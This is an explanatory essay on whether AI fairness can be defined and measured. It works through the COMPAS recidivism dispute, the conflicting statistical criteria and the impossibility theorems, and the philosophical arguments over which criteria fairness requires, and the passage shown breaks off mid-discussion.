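# Can AI fairness be defined and measured, and what does fairness require in an unfair world?

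## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system is fair?

AI fairness is a field of research on whether AI systems give people their due, and especially whether they treat some groups worse than others. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists all work in it. Much of their research concerns systems that help institutions allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans, jobs or release from jail. People also complain of unfairness in systems that allocate nothing, such as search engines, chatbots and the face recognition that unlocks a phone. But most of the field's vocabulary, and the dispute that made it famous, come from systems that score people.

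The questions are older than the technology. In the 1960s and 1970s, around the time of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers proposed several competing ways to measure unfair discrimination. They never agreed on when to prefer one measure over another, and by the end of the 1970s the discussion had mostly stopped. It resumed in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

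### From past cases to a decision

A bank that wants to automate its lending starts with records of past loans. Each record holds what the bank knew about the borrower at the time (income, debts, years in the same job) and what happened afterwards. The outcome the bank wants to predict, here whether the borrower repaid, is the target variable. A machine learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the known facts to the target variable and produces a model. The model takes a new applicant's details and returns a risk score, which is the estimated probability of the outcome. A score of 0.8 means an estimated 80 percent chance of repayment.

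To use a score to make decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. The bank might lend at 0.8 and above. If it raises the threshold to 0.9 and keeps the same model, it will make fewer bad loans but turn away more people who would have repaid. The bank can estimate both numbers from its old records, but it can't use them to work out how many good customers it should be willing to refuse to avoid one default.

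Scores are also hard to check. When face recognition unlocks a phone, the system is either right or wrong about who is holding it. A forecast of 0.7 for a single borrower can't be checked this way, because neither repayment nor default would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that such a forecast can be accurate if seven in ten of the people with that score have the outcome. The common statistical definitions of fairness also apply to groups of people, because they compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another.

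### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The program takes in 137 items from the defendant's answers and criminal records and returns scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The items don't include race, but one is whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. The tool is still around. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 University of New Mexico evaluation, covers four years of its use at a county jail.

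The dispute began when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, that the software was biased against black defendants. They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where officials use COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. They matched the scores to court records and counted a person as reoffending if a new arrest followed within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gives for the score. They counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. The counts below come from the accompanying methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

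| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Most of the field's basic terms are ways of dividing one of these numbers by another.

- The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. Here it is 51 percent for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454).
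- The false positive rate is, of the people who lack the outcome, the share the model flags as having it. Among black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 805 of 1,795, or 45 percent. Among white defendants it flagged 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent.
- The false negative rate is, of the people who have the outcome, the share the model fails to flag. It comes to 28 percent for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 percent for white defendants (461 of 966).
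- Predictive parity holds when, of the people flagged, the same share in each group has the outcome. The shares are 63 percent (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent (505 of 854), which is close.

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were about 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have received a low score.

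Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique that defended COMPAS by predictive parity, the standard that a judge should be able to read a flag the same way whoever the defendant is. COMPAS flagged 805 black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all black defendants with no new arrest and got 45 percent, much higher than the rate for white defendants. Northpointe's preferred measure divides it by all black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37 percent, slightly lower than the 41 percent for white defendants.

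Calibration within groups resembles predictive parity but is stricter, because it considers each score separately instead of lumping together all scores above a threshold. In every group, a share s of the people given score s must have the outcome. If a bank's model is calibrated in this sense, seven in ten of the black applicants it scores at 0.7 should repay, and the same share of the white applicants. COMPAS's scores of 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so the full definition does not apply to them, but one can still check whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, checked this for about 5,000 of the defendants in ProPublica's data. At a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended, and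 the rates matched about as closely at the other nine scores.

Both sets of figures can be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the sample that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, 52 percent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white defendants. If a score means the same thing in both groups, the group with the higher base rate will have a larger share of its members at the high scores, and COMPAS labeled 58 percent of the black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 33 percent of the white defendants. Some people with high scores never reoffend, so in the group with more high scores, a larger share of the non-reoffenders also get high scores. The gap that ProPublica found therefore follows arithmetically from the equality that Northpointe advertised, and the same is true of any imperfect tool when base rates differ.

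Both sides made mistakes. Northpointe complained that ProPublica's threshold was too low and inflated the false positives, but the disparity grew when ProPublica flagged only the "high" scores. Among defendants with no new arrest, 16 percent of black defendants were then flagged, against 5 percent of white ones. ProPublica had a weaker answer to Northpointe's complaint that it had neglected base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* relies on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. A flag multiplied the odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. That does not follow, because white defendants started from lower odds. The table also contradicts it, since 59 percent of flagged white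 defendants were arrested again, against 63 percent of flagged black defendants.

The data also contained an error that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only when they had no new arrest. It should have removed another 998 people, all of them reoffenders. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent for black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and the share of flagged people who reoffended falls to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The correction therefore does more damage to the case made by Northpointe, which had reused the dataset, because the racial gap in the share of flagged people who reoffended widens from four points to six. But it doesn't settle the dispute,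 because the parties disagreed about which of several correct numbers is relevant to fairness.

### Worse than others, or worse than one's due

*Machine Bias* opens with two arrests. Brisha Borden was an 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanors. She and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when the child's mother came running. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools from a Home Depot. The goods in each case were worth between $80 and $90. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse break-in.

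Borden could object to her score in at least two ways. She could say that Prater got a better rating despite a far worse record. Or she could say, without mentioning Prater, that no one should be labeled "high risk" because of a juvenile record and a questionnaire. The first complaint is comparative and the second is non-comparative, a distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg made in 1974. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that justice gives each person his due, but that in some cases "one's due is determined independently of that of other people", while in others it depends on how he stands in relation to them.

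The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* uses the standard example of a pie. To know how large a slice John may claim, we need to know how many others have a claim and what principle governs the sharing. If someone has already promised John the whole pie, we need only facts about John. The two standards can also conflict. Suppose several candidates deserve an academic honor, but there are fewer honors than candidates. Honoring some of them wrongs the rest by comparison, while honoring nobody treats them all alike but gives each less than they deserve.

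Something similar can happen with error rates. A court could close the gap in false positives by flagging harmless white defendants more often, until the rate was 45 percent for everyone. This would remove the comparative complaint without making any black defendant better off, and it would give many white defendants a noncomparative complaint, because they would be wrongly flagged.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute were arguing about comparative fairness, and each could appeal to the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. Applying the maxim requires deciding which cases are alike. If two defendants are alike when neither goes on to reoffend, they should be equally likely to be flagged, which supports ProPublica's objection. Northpointe can answer that defendants are alike when they have the same score, in which case they should be equally likely to reoffend.

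Non-comparative complaints got less attention, although there were grounds for them. Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores, and defendants rarely had a chance to challenge their assessments. A defendant can object to that without knowing how anyone else fared, and the objection would stand even if rates were equal between groups. Some philosophers would keep the word "fairness" for comparative matters and call the rest "justice". American constitutional law makes roughly the same distinction between the equal protection clause and the due process clause. The literature on algorithms covers both kinds of complaint.

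### A fair prediction and a fair allocation

Paul Zilly might have had a different complaint, about how his risk scores were used. Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and in 2013 his lawyer and the prosecutor agreed on a year in county jail. Then the judge saw his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of violent crime, said they were "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison followed by three years of supervision. A high score is not supposed to lengthen a sentence in Wisconsin; the scores are mainly for deciding who is eligible for probation or treatment. Virginia has used a risk tool to steer nonviolent offenders away from prison, and Angwin and colleagues report that in 2014 judges there sent nearly half of the people they assessed with it to alternatives. Courts can use an estimate of risk to justify either prison or an alternative,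 and the estimate doesn't determine which they choose.

Questions about whether an AI system is fair can concern its predictions or the allocations based on them. A prediction is an estimate about a person, which can be judged by its accuracy and by whether it errs evenly across groups. An allocation gives somebody something or takes it away, so judging it also requires asking whether they ought to have it. The two are easily confused because computer scientists often write as though the model's output were the decision. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness belongs more properly to the whole system, the prediction together with the rule for acting on it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) draws a similar distinction and criticizes the literature for often neglecting the question of who should get how much.

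The threshold is where one turns into the other. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes the labels "low" and "high" as policy decisions: whether a 20 percent chance of missing a court date leads to a cell depends on how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate. The consequences attached to the label are a choice as well. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought Northpointe's standard indispensable for the scores, and still held that the burden of errors on black defendants obliged officials to look for other policies, such as dropping money bail in favor of electronic monitoring. Under such a policy COMPAS could produce the same false positives in the same proportions, and each of them would cost the defendant an ankle bracelet and not his freedom before trial. (Whether a court may detain anyone for what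 they might do is a further question, about the institution more than the software.)

To ask whether an AI system is fair is to ask about fairness in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "algorithmic fairness" refers to disputes over whether a given use of an algorithm is fair in the sense that anything else is, and the term does not name a morally distinctive kind of fairness. The entry also identifies a central gap in the literature: scholars seldom say what they think fairness requires, so they often talk past one another.

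One question throughout the subject is therefore whether fairness can be defined precisely enough to measure, or whether measurements only ever capture parts of it. The other question comes from the records that models learn from. COMPAS predicts new arrests, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same offense. But suppose the records were perfect, and the difference in base rates were real and stemmed from past injustice. A model could then describe the world correctly, and it would still be unclear what fairness requires when that world is unjust.

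## Why can no system satisfy every statistical definition of fairness?

The COMPAS dispute was one case of a general conflict. When two groups have the predicted outcome at different rates, the common fairness criteria contradict one another, whatever model an institution uses. The proofs are short, and most mainly involve counting people.

### Three families of criteria

Most statistical criteria for fairness relate a person's score S, their outcome Y (1 if they have it, 0 if not) and their group G. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sorts these criteria into the field's usual three families.

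| Family | Condition on the score | What it becomes once there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | S has the same distribution in both groups | Statistical parity: each group receives the favorable decision at the same rate |
| Separation | Among people with the same Y, S has the same distribution in both groups | Equalized odds: false positive and false negative rates are the same in each group |
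| Sufficiency | Among people with the same S, the same share of each group has Y = 1 | Predictive parity: of the people flagged, the same share in each group has the outcome |

Calibration within groups is the version of sufficiency in which, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the predicted outcome equals that score. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) points out that this does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score 0.7 or above, and most of the approved white applicants score 0.9 while most of the approved black applicants score 0.7. A larger share of the white borrowers will repay, even though each score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups.

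Independence is the easiest criterion to check because it doesn't use the outcome. Separation requires reliable records of what happened to people, which institutions don't always have, as Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. But a model can satisfy independence and still get outcomes wrong. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, de Raaij (2026) imagines two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A classifier judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. It satisfies independence because it selects two people from each group, though the two it selects from the second group are unqualified.

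### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a group of N people has base rate p. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

In this group pN people have the outcome. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiply the two to get the number of wrong flags, then divide by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome. N cancels, and the result is the false positive rate:

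FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any table of counts. For the black defendants in ProPublica's data, the three factors are about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is the 45 percent false positive rate that ProPublica reported. Chouldechova points out that if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but differ in p, their false positive rates must also differ.

For example, a model might predict a bad outcome, such as a new arrest, for two groups of 100 people each. Fifty people in group A have that outcome, and 20 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80 percent of the people who have the outcome, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

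| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Have the outcome, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Lack the outcome, flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Lack the outcome, not flagged | 40 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

Equalizing the last row is possible, but another measure then becomes unequal. Raising B's rate to 20 percent means flagging 12 more harmless people, after which only 16 of B's 32 flags are correct. Lowering A's rate to 5 percent while keeping 80 percent of A's flags correct allows only 12 or 13 flags, so the model would miss 40 of the 50 people in A it was built to find.

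The identity does allow an imperfect model to satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds if it never flags anyone wrongly. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. Such a model could find 40 of the 50 people in A and 16 of the 20 in B, which is 80 percent in each group. It still wouldn't fully satisfy sufficiency, because people it didn't flag would have a 17 percent risk in A and a 5 percent risk in B.

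### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, close that gap by working with whole scores instead of flags. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people who lack the outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning the same for people who have the outcome.

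The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. This result is stronger because the balance conditions are weaker than separation, since they compare only averages and not whole distributions.

In outline, the proof starts with calibration, which implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. (If ten people score 0.7, seven of them have the outcome, and the ten scores add up to seven.) Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of people who lack the outcome, and y the average score of people who have it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y. For groups A and B above, this gives x = 1 − y and x = 0.25 × (1 − y), and both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0.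 Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

Neither exception is of much immediate use. Human behavior can rarely be predicted perfectly. When base rates are equal, a system can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though better scores may also exist. The proof holds regardless of where the scores come from, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limits as a program.

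The conflict arises even for a lending policy that most people would call fair. De Raaij supposes that a bank knows every applicant's true probability of repayment and lends to anyone at 75 percent or above. In one group the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and in the other from 50 to 100 percent. The bank turns away 56 percent of the people who would have repaid in the first group, but only 42 percent in the second. The rates differ because the first group also includes people with probabilities below 50 percent, some of whom would have repaid.

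Independence also conflicts with the other two families. Within each group, calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores and independence fails. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both separation and independence only if it is useless. Suppose the model finds 80 percent of the people with the outcome and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest, in both groups. It flags 50 people in A and 32 in B because A has more people with the outcome. The totals would be equal only if the model flagged people with and without the outcome at the same rate, and then a flag would carry no information. Matsui Smola and Smola prove in general that when base rates differ, no score other than a perfect one can be informative and satisfy two of the three families. Bargh advises institutions to compare base rates before committing to statistical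 parity.

Predictive parity alone is easier to combine with statistical parity, because it concerns only the people the model flags. The model could flag 20 people in each group and be right about 16 in each. But then 34 of the 80 people it did not flag in A would have the outcome, compared with 4 of the 80 in B.

### How much unfairness remains

These results establish that something has to give, without establishing how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply a quantity. They assume a globally calibrated score, which means that among all people with score s, both groups pooled, a share s has the outcome. They then measure two kinds of gap between the groups. Miscalibration is the gap in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the gap in average score among people with the same outcome. Each gap gets a weight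 of q(1 − q) times the share of the population it concerns, where q is the proportion of those people who belong to group A. When the outcome is binary,

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome. The difference in group prevalence is group A's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of the people who lack it. In the example, this is 50/70 − 50/130, or about 0.33. A score with a mean squared error of 0.15 therefore leaves a total of about 0.049, however the designer divides it.

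The same calculation works for the yes-or-no model in the table if a flag counts as a score of 0.8 and no flag as a score of 0.108, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. The model's mean squared error is 0.118 and its total is 0.039. About 0.016 of the total comes from the gap in false positive rates. The other 0.023 comes from the difference among unflagged people, since 20 percent of them have the outcome in A and 5 percent in B.

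If the institution removes the gap in false positive rates by flagging 12 more harmless people in B, imbalance falls to zero. But the mean squared error rises to about 0.15, and total unfairness rises to almost 0.05, all of it miscalibration.

This is typical of fairness interventions, and the identity explains why. For a given target variable, the population fixes the difference in group prevalence, so the total can change only through the mean squared error. Most interventions adjust thresholds, add randomness or penalize one kind of gap during training. These changes give the model no new information about anyone, so at best they redistribute the total, and if they reduce accuracy, the total grows. Better information reduces the total. A model that has little information about a person has to score them by what happened to people who resemble them, which raises the scores of harmless members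 of a high-risk group. The better the model can distinguish individuals, the less it relies on such resemblances.

Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data, using more and more facts about each defendant. As the error fell, so did the total, as the identity predicts. They also tried fairness methods from two standard software toolkits, and methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and increase the total. As they increased the penalty on imbalance among reoffenders, that imbalance shrank, but miscalibration and the total grew.

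They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, which is true of the total but can mislead about individual gaps. The gaps are added with their signs, so one that disadvantages group A cancels one that disadvantages group B, and a model with a total near zero may contain two large gaps in opposite directions. A gain in accuracy can shrink the total while a particular gap widens. The total also gives little weight to gaps that affect small groups. If a minority makes up 1 percent of the population throughout, the weight q(1 − q) is about 0.01, and even a severe gap against it adds almost nothing. The paper calls the total an "unfairness budget" but makes clear that the identity doesn't settle which division of it is ethically acceptable.

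### No finite checklist is enough

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that meeting a finite list of criteria, even compatible ones, cannot show that a model is fair, if being fair means that no criterion of this kind would reveal a difference between the groups.

Suppose an auditor compares the average income of two groups of applicants and finds them equal. The spread of incomes may still differ. If the spread is also equal, one group may still have more very high earners, balanced by more people just below the middle. Each check compares one average between the groups, and a continuous quantity like income has infinitely many aspects to compare. In the proof, the difference between the groups is an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction. The arrow can have zero length in any finite number of directions without being zero.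 The criterion that measures along the arrow itself then detects the difference. Unlike the conflicts above, this result doesn't depend on base rates.

The theorem is correct but less alarming than it sounds. The violated criterion may concern a difference irrelevant to the decision, and the paper acknowledges that whether it matters depends on the application. A finite list of criteria is enough if the data can take only finitely many values, or if only a limited class of criteria is of interest. Even otherwise, a few well-chosen criteria can capture most of the difference between groups. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two was too small to measure, though those two were chosen mathematically to capture as much variation in the data as possible and are not criteria that a court would recognize. Under the theorem, a system that passes every test on the list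 may still not treat the groups alike in every respect.

### Tolerating small gaps

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality on every criterion at once, but few people would object to false positive rates of 10 percent in one group and 11 percent in another. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculates what is possible if the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV may each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. Many combinations of the three stay within that margin when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. There are most combinations when base rates are near 50 percent and flags are usually correct.

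They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and US census data. Of the 32 pairs of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, only three had no solution. One of the three was the German exam in Ukrainian school data, where 27 percent of rural students and 9 percent of urban students had the outcome. For commuting times by race in New York, the largest gap between groups was wider, at about 21 points, but the rates were nearer 50 percent, and solutions existed when the system selected between 5 and 55 percent of people.

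This evidence is limited because the search used the recorded outcomes to pick a set of people who satisfied the criteria. That proves an acceptable selection exists, but a real model has to find one using only information available beforehand, and Bell and colleagues leave open how it would do so. Dividing people into finer groups, for example by race and sex together, also never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it.

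A margin of five points can also hide a large relative difference. In the example of groups A and B, a more selective model could find 75 percent of the people with the outcome in A and 80 percent in B, with 90 and 85 percent of its flags correct. The false positive rates would be 8.3 and 3.5 percent. Every gap is within five points, yet a person in A without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in B. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues for comparing ratios because a difference in points can obscure disproportionate harm when rates are low. American employment law has long used a ratio. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, the four-fifths rule treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the most favored group's as evidence of adverse impact.

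Allowing small gaps helps less when the criteria are statistical parity and equalized odds. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the share of true cases a model flags can exceed its false positive rate by at most the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. The base rates of A and B differ by 30 points, so if each of the other gaps may be five points, the limit is 10/30, or 33 points. For the model in the table, that difference is 60 points in A and 75 in B, so an institution that insisted on both criteria would have to give up about half of the model's ability to distinguish true cases from the rest.

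### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorems assume that a person either has the outcome or doesn't. Many outcomes are amounts, such as the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays, and for these exact fairness is sometimes possible. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model's data show only whether a person is in the upper or the lower half. The model predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower, but within each half outcomes are distributed the same way in both groups. The groups' average outcomes are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are far from perfect. Still, people who get the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction.

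The example works only if the groups differ in what the model observes and in nothing else. The paper also proves that the impossibility returns if one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome does. The example avoids this because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

It also stops working if an institution turns the amount into a yes-or-no question instead of acting on the amount itself. Suppose a lender cares only whether borrowers repay more than three quarters of the loan, and approves everyone with the higher prediction. Among borrowers who don't repay that much, the lender would have approved 82 percent in the better-off group and 5 percent in the other.

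### Changing the base rates

If unequal base rates cause the conflict, an institution could try to equalize them by resampling its records until the outcome is equally common in both groups, but this changes only the data, not the people it describes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a test by Sariola and colleagues (2026) on hiring data. After resampling, the model appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when they measured it with data from audit studies. In these studies, researchers typically send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

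The system can also change the real base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying their taxes, knowing that an algorithm will classify them. Complying has a cost, which varies from person to person, but it raises the chance of a favorable decision. The increase is the rate of favorable decisions among people who comply minus the rate among people who don't. A person complies if the cost is no more than this increase multiplied by how much better off a favorable decision would leave them.

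An institution can use this by first adding randomness to its decisions to equalize the error rates, and then adjusting the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, predictive parity follows. But the same decision must often then have different consequences for different groups. In one example, 50 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other would comply without any incentive, and complying is more burdensome throughout the second group. No common level of stakes can equalize the compliance rates in this case, so the institution has to offer the disadvantaged group larger rewards or threaten it with larger penalties.

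Equal stakes are sometimes enough to equalize compliance. In another example, where costs vary more within one of the groups, a strong enough incentive brings compliance to 84 percent in both. But in a third, the only equal stakes that work are negative, so the institution has to punish compliance until it falls from 50 percent in one group and 84 percent in the other to 16 percent in both. This outcome satisfies error-rate balance and predictive parity as well as the one where both groups reach 84 percent.

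None of this contradicts the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which makes an exception for equal base rates. Penn and Patty show that institutions can sometimes make base rates equal. Their model does not apply where the outcome is already fixed, as with a medical diagnosis, and it requires people to know roughly how the algorithm will treat them.

An institution can only approach the remaining exception, perfect prediction. Than describes what happens when it can't get equally close for every group. If no rule can have an error rate below 10 percent in one group, then equal error rates mean at least 10 percent in every group, however predictable the others are. Than also argues that limited data alone makes disparity unavoidable, even where a perfect rule exists, but the proof is less convincing. It shows that the ratio of the groups' errors can be forced to at least 1/4 on average,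 which perfectly equal errors would also satisfy, since their ratio is 1.

### Is fairness itself impossible?

These theorems show that certain equalities between rates cannot hold together. Nobody has proved that fairness itself is impossible, although commentators often call the results "the impossibility of fairness". That conclusion would follow only if fairness required all of those equalities, which mathematics cannot establish. Chouldechova warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of their definitions over the others. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that, outside the two exceptions, any set of risk scores is open to some natural criticism on grounds of bias.

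The mathematics shows that calibration and equalized odds can conflict, but not whether violating either one is unfair. If equalized odds turned out to be a poor guide to fairness in lending, a bank would do nothing wrong merely by violating it, and the conflict with calibration would be harmless. If both criteria express something that people are owed, then every imperfect system wrongs somebody when base rates differ, and the institution has to decide whom to wrong and how much.

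## Does any statistical criterion capture what fairness is?

Since the criteria conflict, philosophers have asked which of them fairness really requires, and whether it requires any.

A statistical criterion could be sufficient for fairness, so that every system that satisfies it is fair, or necessary, so that every system that violates it is unfair. Most of the dispute is about necessary conditions, and few philosophers defend a sufficient one. One reason is a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a bank wants to turn away black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at the same rate, so the scores are calibrated within both groups. But most black applicants live in poorer zip codes, and the bank rejects them as it intended. Fleisher collects this case and similar ones against other criteria in *Algorithmic Fairness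 Criteria as Evidence*.

### A fair predictor that violates ten criteria

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests whether a criterion is necessary for fairness by checking whether an obviously fair predictor can violate it. Suppose everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

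Room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
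| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Of people predicted heads, share who get heads | 75% | 60% |
| Of people predicted tails, share who get tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

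Each row corresponds to a proposed criterion, and the rooms differ on all ten. The eleventh criterion on Hedden's list, calibration within groups, holds. Nine of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the share of heads also matches the score for the other three score values.

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do as well. If it is fair, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to even odds, which makes their flips harder to predict. Error rates average over everyone in a group, so they partly measure how many hard cases the group contains.

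Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals in virtue of their membership in a group, not whether decisions based on it are unfair. The argument for calibration is tentative. The coin case can't violate calibration, but that doesn't show that fairness requires it. The positive argument is that if a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance in one group and a 60 percent chance in another, anyone who relied on the score would seem to be treating people differently because of their group.

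### Rooms have no history

A single exception is enough to refute the claim that a statistical criterion is necessary for fairness, even if the exception involves rooms rather than races. Hedden concedes that nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and that the room doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects both how people live and what the records contain about them.

That is right if the claim covers every possible pair of groups. But the coin case doesn't refute the narrower claim that certain rates must be equal when one of the groups has suffered injustice, because neither of its groups has. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) take this narrower position. They say that reasons to care about unequal performance can depend on context, "rather than being applicable in every logically possible world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).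 Hedden also has a version with real behavior, such as loan defaults, and an unjust background. But the groups are still rooms that people enter at random, so this version doesn't answer Lazar and Stone either.

Another objection is that each label gives the coin's own chance of landing heads, while a real algorithm infers one person's risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues (2022) argue that criteria such as equal false positive rates apply only to inferences of that kind. Fleisher answers with a modified case in which the coins come from factory runs, all the coins in a run share a bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from the same run landed. The predictor now infers each coin's chance of heads from similar coins, and the numbers in the table stay the same.

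This repair works only because each coin belongs to a single run, which determines its chances. It doesn't extend to people, who belong to many groups at once.

### What does a score of 8 mean?

The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score "mean the same thing" in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it can't give a score a single meaning for an individual. Emily is a white woman aged 20, and a risk tool gives her a score of 8. Among people with that score, 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of black people have the outcome, as do 80 percent of 20-year-olds and 80 percent of 35-year-olds, the only two ages in the example. But the rate is 92.5 percent for men, 67.5 percent for women, and 70 percent for white 20-year-old women like Emily.

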